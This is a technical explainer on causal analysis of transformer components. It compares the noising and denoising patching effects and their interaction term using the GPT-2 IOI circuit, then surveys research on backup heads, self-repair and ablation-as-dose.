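Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the activations of component M on each. The bypass is every route by which the input reaches the output without passing through M. Write Y(a) for the output of the ordinary clean run, and Y(a, M(a′)) for the output when the model runs on the clean prompt with M set to its corrupted value. Two prompts then give four runs:

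| | M clean | M corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)), the noising run |
| Bypass corrupted | Y(a′, M(a)), the denoising run | Y(a′) |

Three quantities follow from these runs:

- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- interaction effect: INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Noising measures the NIE, which is what the output loses when M alone is corrupted. Denoising measures the PIE, which is what the output gains when M alone is clean. Adding INT to the PIE cancels two terms and leaves the NIE:

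PIE + INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = NIE.

INT is therefore the effect on Y of switching M from its corrupted to its clean activation when the bypass is clean, minus the same effect when the bypass is corrupted. The formula stays the same if M and the bypass swap roles, so INT can't be attributed to either alone. The total effect, Y(a) − Y(a′), equals PIE + PDE + INT, where PDE is the pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). Epidemiologists use the same four-term formula as INT for what they call mediated interaction, as in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*.

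Statisticians use the names NIE and PIE in two ways. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001), Pearl defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its reference value, so if the corrupted prompt is the reference, his natural indirect effect is the quantity labelled PIE above. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives both versions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reserve "natural" for the noising effect because noising is the more common experiment, and NIE has that meaning below. Vig and colleagues' formula also describes noising when the change runs from clean to corrupted, but it has the opposite sign because it counts movement towards the corrupted output as positive.

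### AND, OR and addition

Suppose that M and its bypass B each carry a single number, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The three effects depend on how the network combines the numbers:

| Output | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

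When the output is the larger of M's and B's activations, M appears to do nothing under noising and everything under denoising. Both measurements are correct, because M adds something only if B is absent. When the output is the product of the two activations, the results reverse, because M's activation is useless without B's. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of this product case from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works.

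These are the OR and AND circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain why noising and denoising disagree. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add the third row of the table, which both methods detect and which they call an ADDER gate. They propose running a circuit search each way and comparing the results. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The comparison works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one keeps more edges, some ADDER edges will look like AND or OR edges.

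Most searches use noising alone. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search that works backwards from the output, overwriting edges with corrupted activations to test which ones matter. At an OR gate, overwriting the first edge has no effect, so the search discards it. The other edge is then the only working input, so the search keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which edge ends up in the circuit. Because one input is enough, the circuit can still reproduce the model's behaviour and score highly on faithfulness despite the missing edge.

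Real components rarely behave like pure gates. INT extends the AND/OR account to graded effects, but its sign doesn't always indicate which gate a component resembles, as the IOI heads below show.

### Why every component has a bypass

In statistics, *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) examines when experiments can determine a treatment's effect along selected routes. In its example, patients take AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches, and they take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Every variable except headaches affects survival directly.

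Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia must then have two values at once, because it has to affect survival directly as it would with AZT but affect antibiotic use as it would without AZT. No experiment can answer this question, because no patient is in both conditions. The same question can be answered for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

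A variable in pneumonia's position is called a recanting witness, a term that *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains. The treatment affects this variable along a selected path, and the variable then affects the outcome along both a selected path and an excluded one. The name refers to a witness who gives an account and then withdraws it.

For every component of a transformer, the residual stream it reads is a recanting witness. If an attention head reads the stream x and outputs h, the stream after that layer's attention step is r + h, where the bypass r is the sum of x and the other heads' outputs. (For an MLP layer, r is the stream that the layer reads.) Since x affects both r and h, isolating the route through h means giving x its clean value where it feeds the head and its corrupted value where it feeds the bypass. The denoising run does this by producing r′ + h, where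 r′ is the corrupted bypass.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) expresses the same quantity for patients as Y(a\*, Z(a\*), M(a, Z(a))). The witness, Z, takes its untreated value on one route and its treated value on the other. Medical researchers generally cannot identify this quantity without stronger assumptions.

The recanting witness and the interaction are separate problems, though Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the witness as a reason to expect that patching will not isolate a component's contribution. If the output were r + h, there would still be a recanting witness, but NIE and PIE would be equal. A drug can also interact with aspirin when nothing qualifies as a recanting witness. The residual stream always provides a bypass around M, and the later nonlinear layers determine whether M and the bypass interact.

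### A measurement that clinical trials cannot make

Y(a′, M(a)) is a cross-world counterfactual, the outcome under treatment a′ when the mediator has the value it would have had under treatment a. In Pearl's example, a drug makes patients take aspirin. To find the drug's natural direct effect, researchers would have to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without the drug, which would require testing everyone twice.

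Causal mediation analyses usually rely on an assumption called cross-world independence. It says that the value a patient's mediator would take without treatment carries no information about how that patient would respond to treatment if the mediator were set to a given level. Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that nobody can verify this, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as doubtful.

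The assumption can matter a great deal. Imagine a trial that randomly assigns both the drug and aspirin, and in which treated patients recover half the time with or without aspirin. Suppose also that half of untreated patients choose to take aspirin, and that half of untreated patients recover. Andrews and Didelez's bounds then allow a direct effect anywhere from −50 to +50 percentage points, however large the trial is, because if each treated patient took aspirin only if they would have taken it untreated, all of them might recover or none might.

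Andrews and Didelez also show how the assumption can fail even when a study looks free of confounding. Suppose that a gene slows people's walking by damaging their knees and also worsens scarring after surgery. A knee replacement removes the gene's effect on walking but leaves a scar. The gene therefore affects walking speed only in people without surgery, and affects quality of life through scarring only in people with it, so neither group shows confounding between walking speed and quality of life. The confounding appears only when a researcher combines a person's quality of life after surgery with the walking speed that the same person would have had without it.

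According to Andrews and Didelez, Robins and Greenland pointed out that checking the cross-world independence assumption would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which each person returns exactly to their earlier state between treatments. A neural network allows this because a forward pass leaves its weights unchanged. NIE, PIE and INT can therefore be computed exactly for each pair of prompts, without assuming cross-world independence. The mixed runs may still put the network in states that no prompt produces.

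### What makes the interaction large

Let Ψ be the output as a function of the residual stream that M writes to. Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean moves M's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. The four runs place the stream at the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are δ_M and δ_B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram, and the last factor is the greatest curvature over that region. In the toy case M × B, both sides have length 1 and the curvature is 1, so the bound equals the actual interaction. The max function isn't smooth, so this formula doesn't cover it, but the four-run definition still does. The standard operations in transformers such as GPT-2 are smooth enough for the result to hold.

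INT is zero if either M or the bypass doesn't change between the prompts. It is also zero if their effects on the output add up, as they do when everything downstream is linear. In six IOI heads with different roles, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

Vig and colleagues assumed there was no interaction after finding that the noising and denoising effects of attention heads were nearly equal on WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing gender bias. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this near-equality to prompts that differed by a single pronoun, which kept δ_M and δ_B small. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify the assumption in general. A small interaction can still reorder heads whose effects are close together, and on the gender-bias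 task the rankings by NIE and by PIE agree only moderately.

That result comes from a comparison across five tasks. For each task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by average NIE and again by average PIE, then computed the correlation between the rankings:

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
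| IOI | The names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | All names change and none repeats | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | All names change and none repeats | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

(In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.)

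Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the two prompts are in meaning. This fits the highest and lowest correlations in GPT-2 small, but similar wording does not reliably predict a high correlation. The Greater-Than prompts differ by only two digits, yet their correlation is about as low as when every name in the IOI sentence changes. The bound depends on how far activations move and how curved the later computation is, and both vary between models. For the same kind of IOI prompts, the correlation is 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Correlations over all heads also include the order of heads that hardly matter, so a low correlation does not by itself show that the ranking of the most important heads changes.

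### The IOI heads under both measures

In the IOI circuit, the most important heads do change places. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with corrupted prompts that had new names and no repetition. These are the results for some of the heads, in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets:

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
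|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 (8) | 0.991 (3) | 0.794 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

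Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Corrupting head 9.6 in the clean run even improves the model's performance, so a researcher who corrupted heads one at a time would class this head, one of the three name movers, as harmful.

Noising also underrates the four backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found to behave most like the main name movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

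Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 (the size of the published circuit) by NIE, but only head 5.5 does by PIE. These heads help the model identify which name to avoid. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name and usually doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring the signal about the repeated name gives the name movers nothing useful to copy. The signal has an effect only when the rest of the network has processed the clean sentence, so almost all of that effect appears as INT.

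PIE also varies so much across pairs of prompts that, for 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean. The large sample makes each mean precise, but this does not imply that the head contributes a similar amount on every prompt.

### Interactions between heads

INT measures how a head interacts with everything else at once. To find out which other components are responsible, researchers can ablate two heads together. Their cross-interaction, written xINT, is the change in one head's noising effect once the other is already ablated:

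xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(∅) − Y(A, B),

where Y(A) is the output with head A ablated and Y(∅) is the output of the intact model. In the toy cases, xINT is −1 for the product, because M's effect vanishes once B is gone, and +1 for the maximum, because M begins to matter. These signs are the reverse of INT's. INT subtracts the effect beside a corrupted bypass from the effect beside a clean one, and xINT subtracts the other way round.

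The effect of ablating a set of heads is the sum of their individual natural indirect effects (NIEs) plus a cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more heads. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, so individual NIEs cannot in general predict the effect of ablating a group.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. This happened because the effect of the other 118 heads depended on the circuit. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they were helping. When the circuit was ablated, also ablating them raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups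 was −2.52.

A faithfulness score measures the effect of noising the heads outside a circuit while the circuit is intact. It therefore depends on interactions within and between the two groups of heads, and it does not show how the outside heads behave once the circuit is removed.

INT alone cannot distinguish a head that depends on a partner to help from one that depends on a partner to do harm. The S-inhibition heads have negative cross-interactions with all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. These earlier heads supply information that the S-inhibition heads pass on, so each head in a pair becomes less useful without the other, as in an AND. The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with the negative name movers. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 reduces the harm done by negative name mover 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62. Yet the earlier heads and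 the negative name movers both have positive INT.

The backup heads are a further complication. Four backups that resemble name movers have negative INT, which looks like redundancy with the main name movers. If they were redundant, ablating all the name movers together should make each of them matter more. For heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, it changes almost nothing, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02 in size. Other backups do respond:

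- Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31.
- Head 11.2 has almost no INT, but it changes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.
- Heads 10.6 and 11.9 gain smaller amounts, 0.10 and 0.07.

A head with negative INT therefore isn't necessarily a backup, and one with near-zero INT may still be one, so finding backups still requires ablating heads in groups. This weakens Vaidyanathan and colleagues' claim that interaction explains why noising overlooks backups. Interaction does explain the gap between NIE and PIE, but for three of the four heads that resemble name movers, the gap doesn't come from the name movers. The result doesn't refute the original description of these heads, because the two experiments differed. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages and measured the heads' direct effects on the logits, whereas the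 newer experiment used activations from single prompts and measured total effects.

The same pattern appears outside attention heads. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This positive interaction suggests that the two MLPs are partly redundant. An earlier account described the early MLPs largely as a chain, with each relying on those before it, which would imply negative interactions.

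### Benchmarks with almost no interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by turning a short program directly into transformer weights. It stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore changes only the operations that use its output. The effects of the component and its bypass are additive unless one of those operations combines that output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

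Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in the 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a collection of test networks. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Noising and denoising will usually agree on such networks, so a method that relies on either can score well without accounting for interaction. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on GPT-2, where the main name mover ranks first under one and twelfth under the other.

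### Whether to remove interaction or report it

Researchers who want to describe what an attention head does regardless of the rest of the network have a reason to remove interaction effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that this would require searching over combinations of components, which is infeasible in large models. Even in GPT-2 small, the other 143 heads can be ablated or left intact in 2¹⁴³ ways, and a head may have a different effect in each.

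Medical statisticians face the same choice on a smaller scale. When a treatment acts through two mediators in sequence, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* defines eight versions of the indirect effect through the first mediator alone, depending on where the other inputs are held. Some combinations of versions add up to the total effect, but the seemingly natural choice of holding all other inputs at the reference level generally does not.

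Simpler remedies lose information. Ranking by PIE removes INT, but also most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing very similar prompts makes INT small, but with the swapped-name prompts, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with the other prompts. Averaging NIE and PIE would divide the interaction evenly between the component and its bypass, but in the toy cases this gives 0.5 for both the maximum and the product, so the average doesn't distinguish a redundant component from an indispensable one.

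Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that interaction is often informative. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and in their simplified account the inflammation leads to cancer only if the reflux continues and heals otherwise, so the effect of reflux through inflammation is entirely interaction. High doses of radiation, by contrast, damage the gonads permanently and can cause infertility after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. Stopping the reflux can therefore prevent cancer even after inflammation has begun, but stopping the radiation after the gonads are damaged comes too late to prevent infertility.

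Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of neural networks, and the IOI results support it. An induction head with a PIE near zero and a large NIE contributes only in the right context, and reporting both numbers shows this. The extra computation is modest. Measuring NIE for all 144 heads on one pair of prompts takes 146 forward passes, and adding PIE and INT brings the total to 290. If PIE and NIE are large and nearly equal, the researcher can say that the head's contribution does not depend on whether its bypass is clean or corrupted, at least for those prompts. If they differ, the claim has to specify which bypass condition it applies to.

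Interpreting INT is harder than measuring it. The patterns in the IOI circuit's INT values are recognisable because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by function, partly by ablating them together. In a model whose functions are spread across many components, one INT value may combine dozens of unrelated dependencies, and a researcher would have no established groups to compare it with.

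## Backup mechanisms and self-repair

If something else can do a component's job, removing the component may change nothing even though it was contributing, contrary to the assumption behind ablation studies. In several language models, later components change their contribution after an ablation and so preserve part of the behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair. A backup component is one that matters little in the intact network and more after researchers remove another component.

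### Causes and edges with a substitute

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a standard test of causal dependence in 1973. One event depends on another if it would happen given the other and would not happen without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that most interpretability methods rely on this test, which fails in two kinds of case. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if we remove one throw, and neither throw passes the test. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers, so her throw fails the test even though it caused the break.

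Backup components are cases of preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* holds that single ablations find the first component and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup compensates fully, single ablations miss both components. In cases of preemption, researchers can at least ablate the components they have already found and look again. Overdetermination offers no such starting point and may require a search over sets of components. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated exact overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar functions usually add together, so each component has some effect of its own.

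Edge knockouts have the same weakness. At an OR gate, cutting one incoming edge changes nothing while the other still carries its signal. Both signals may even come from the same sender, one directly and the other through a third head. Wang and colleagues' path patching holds every other head at its original value, so the third head still passes on the original signal after the researcher alters the direct one. A knockout with no effect shows that the receiver can do without that edge while its other inputs are intact, but the edge may still carry the information.

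### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the IOI circuit by accident. Most roles in the circuit had several heads, so the team knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and labelled the eight heads with the most direct influence on the logits as backups. Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first mention of the subject, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

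The knockout cannot have changed the outputs of two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7. These heads are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so the name movers' outputs cannot reach them. Only later processing can change the two heads' influence on the logits.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit a substitute, so Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and the description covers only one, removing that one leaves nothing in the described circuit, but the full model still works. A simplified IOI circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, but it failed the completeness test when they removed whole groups of heads.

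They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely on any single one.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated, meaning that its output is replaced with its output on another prompt and the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect. They had expected it to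 lower the logit by more, since ablation might also disrupt later layers.

Ablating a layer had changed how later layers behaved. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. These two responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Later attention layers accounted for much more of the response when the ablated layer was early, but when it was layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

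McGrath and colleagues use a toy model with two versions to show how a component can have no total effect. The output is y = x + f, where x is normally 1 and f is a later component's response:

- **Erasure.** f always equals −x. Setting x to 0 raises f from −1 to 0, and y stays at 0.
- **Self-repair.** f is 0 while x has its normal value and 1 otherwise. Setting x to 0 raises f from 0 to 1, and y stays at 1.

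In both versions f rises by exactly 1, so a researcher who records only how later components change after an ablation cannot tell the two apart. The researcher also needs to know what f contributed before the ablation.

They also ask whether the component responsible for the output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the ones that would compensate for its loss. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help, because it lets one test a cause while holding other facts as they actually were. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If we remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not break the bottle, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. In a network, one can similarly ablate a component while freezing its possible backups at their outputs from the intact run.

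### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

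Some of this happens without any head or neuron responding. Just before the logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's size. A head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream larger, so removing it lowers the scale to S′ and amplifies whatever remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

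Rushing and Nanda found that, across many layers, LayerNorm offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values. They also say that LayerNorm accounts for 30 per cent of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

A second mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose that component P adds x to a logit, and a later neuron N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. Ablating P removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This requires N to read P's output. If N and P only share an upstream cause, ablating P leaves N's subtraction in place. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron alone offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more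 than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

Even for one head, self-repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution. When it exceeded that contribution, ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They were less worried about its effect on finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and partial repair seldom hides an important one. It can still change which borderline components a researcher includes.

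### Looking for what grows after a removal

If a backup becomes important only after another component is gone, researchers can remove that component and see which others gain influence. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a method called CoAx. The researcher supplies a set S of primary components, and CoAx scores every other component u:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u after removing S) − E(effect of ablating u with S intact).

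The effect is the full list of logit changes. E measures its size as the variance of those changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Subtracting the second term excludes components that matter equally in both conditions. The underlying change in u's effect is the sum of all u's interactions with S, which CoAx measures without computing each interaction separately.

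The method rests on a proof that some backups are invisible to standard scores. Let q be 1 while the primary component is present and 0 after its removal. A backup b has activation a, normally 1, and the output contains a signal w multiplied by

q + (1 − q)a.

When q is 1, this expression equals 1 whatever a is, so ablating b does nothing and the output's derivative with respect to a is zero. Now take another component n, whose activation is also 1 but which never affects the output. In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so any score computed from these three quantities is the same for both. When q is 0, the expression reduces to a, and ablating b removes the signal while ablating n still does nothing.

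Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on the IOI circuit by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen published backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guesswork:

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best standard attribution score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
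| CoAx | 0.941 |
| CoAx after removing matched wrong sets instead | about 0.40 |

The last row uses the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how much they disturbed the output. CoAx therefore responds to which heads are missing, not just to how badly the model is damaged. It is less precise at the top of its ranking, where only four of the first eight heads are published backups.

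The published labels came from a similar knockout experiment, so some agreement is likely. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list of five backups without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to names and copy them but contribute little. CoAx recovered these heads with an AUC of 0.983. The second list also shows that the proof has limits, since other evidence from the intact model can reveal backups. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the indirect object gives an AUC of 0.96 on the published labels, but unlike CoAx, this method requires knowing what the backups do.

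To check that the heads matter, they removed the name movers and froze CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so these heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight published backups and 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. A large drop doesn't by itself identify a backup, because freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method lowered the logit difference by 1.36, and none of them was a published backup.

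The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four groups of heads, the average rank correlation between a head's score and its contribution to the repair was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads selected by CoAx to a circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight, but better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### Ablation as a dose

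Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, later components already respond to the ablated component at a fixed rate in the intact model, and the ablation only changes what they respond to. The researchers tested this by changing the signal gradually instead of deleting it.

In their task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement has a false partner that differs in one attribute. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified a core of one or two neurons that accounts for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the answer. They set the core's activation on a scale called the dose, where +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between.

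Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to zero, a standard ablation, gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false one, which doubles it. Researchers who ablate with a fixed value therefore apply a different dose to each prompt without choosing it, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

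At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured a later component's contribution, E, by replacing its activation with the one from the partner statement and recording how much support for the correct answer was lost. Between −1 and +1, they found that

E = own + gain × dose.

"Own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0. A component with a negative gain is called a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is called a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is −0.33 − 0.73 × dose. The neuron lowers support for the correct answer by 1.06 in the intact model (a dose of 1) and by only 0.33 when the core's signal is neutral (a dose of 0). In an ablation study, this difference of 0.73 would be counted as compensation, although the neuron still lowers support for the correct answer.

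Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They could partly predict the size of the gain from the weights alone, by measuring how well the direction in which the core writes aligns with the directions that the later component reads. This alignment had a rank correlation with the measured gain of between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, it doesn't predict the gain's sign, and it predicts a component's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the gain.

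The response is only approximately linear. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted most of the variation at −½ and +½, but curves fitted to the same data predicted it better. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the line no longer fits. The main results also come from a single task with a one-word answer. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response tested. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure, because swapping one natural activation for another doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

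Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative gains. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. Four of the eight published backups qualified, with gains between −0.02 and −0.13. Some of these results are fragile. When the researchers refitted the lines without the intact run, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one earlier head did, even though the core cannot influence it.

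### Recruitment or release

In one account, an ablation recruits a component that was dormant. In the other, it releases opposition that was already there. Ablating both components together can separate the two. Take a perfect backup that supplies an output of 1 only when P is missing, and a counterweight that subtracts 70 per cent of whatever P supplies:

| Output | P and a backup | P and a counterweight |
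|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.3 |
| P ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Second component ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |

After P is removed, ablating the backup destroys the output, but ablating the counterweight changes nothing. In the intact network, the backup has no effect and the counterweight lowers the output.

Neither study's main measurement settles the question. A counterweight frozen at its intact output keeps subtracting after P is gone, so freezing it also lowers the output. The sign of the gain is also inconclusive. In Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes 1 − q. If we treat q as the dose, this is a straight line with an "own" value of 1 and a gain of −1, so a perfectly dormant backup is a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. CoAx has the opposite bias because it detects effects that grow in size, so a component whose opposition fades to nothing scores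 below zero.

Comparing what each component contributes before and after the removal gives better evidence. For the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues give full fits for one neuron per model, and all four neurons still oppose the correct answer at a dose of 0. The neurons support it only at negative doses, where the core pushes towards the wrong answer. This is release, because the neurons never take over the core's function.

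The IOI backups, by contrast, are recruited when the name movers are removed, although they were never fully dormant. Ablating one backup head lowers the logit difference by 0.05 on average in the intact model and by 0.10 after the name movers are removed. This increase varies widely, and some heads gain almost nothing. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would predict. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads start moving names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that the backups can always move names, and that something written to the residual stream between the two sets of heads' inputs usually suppresses them.

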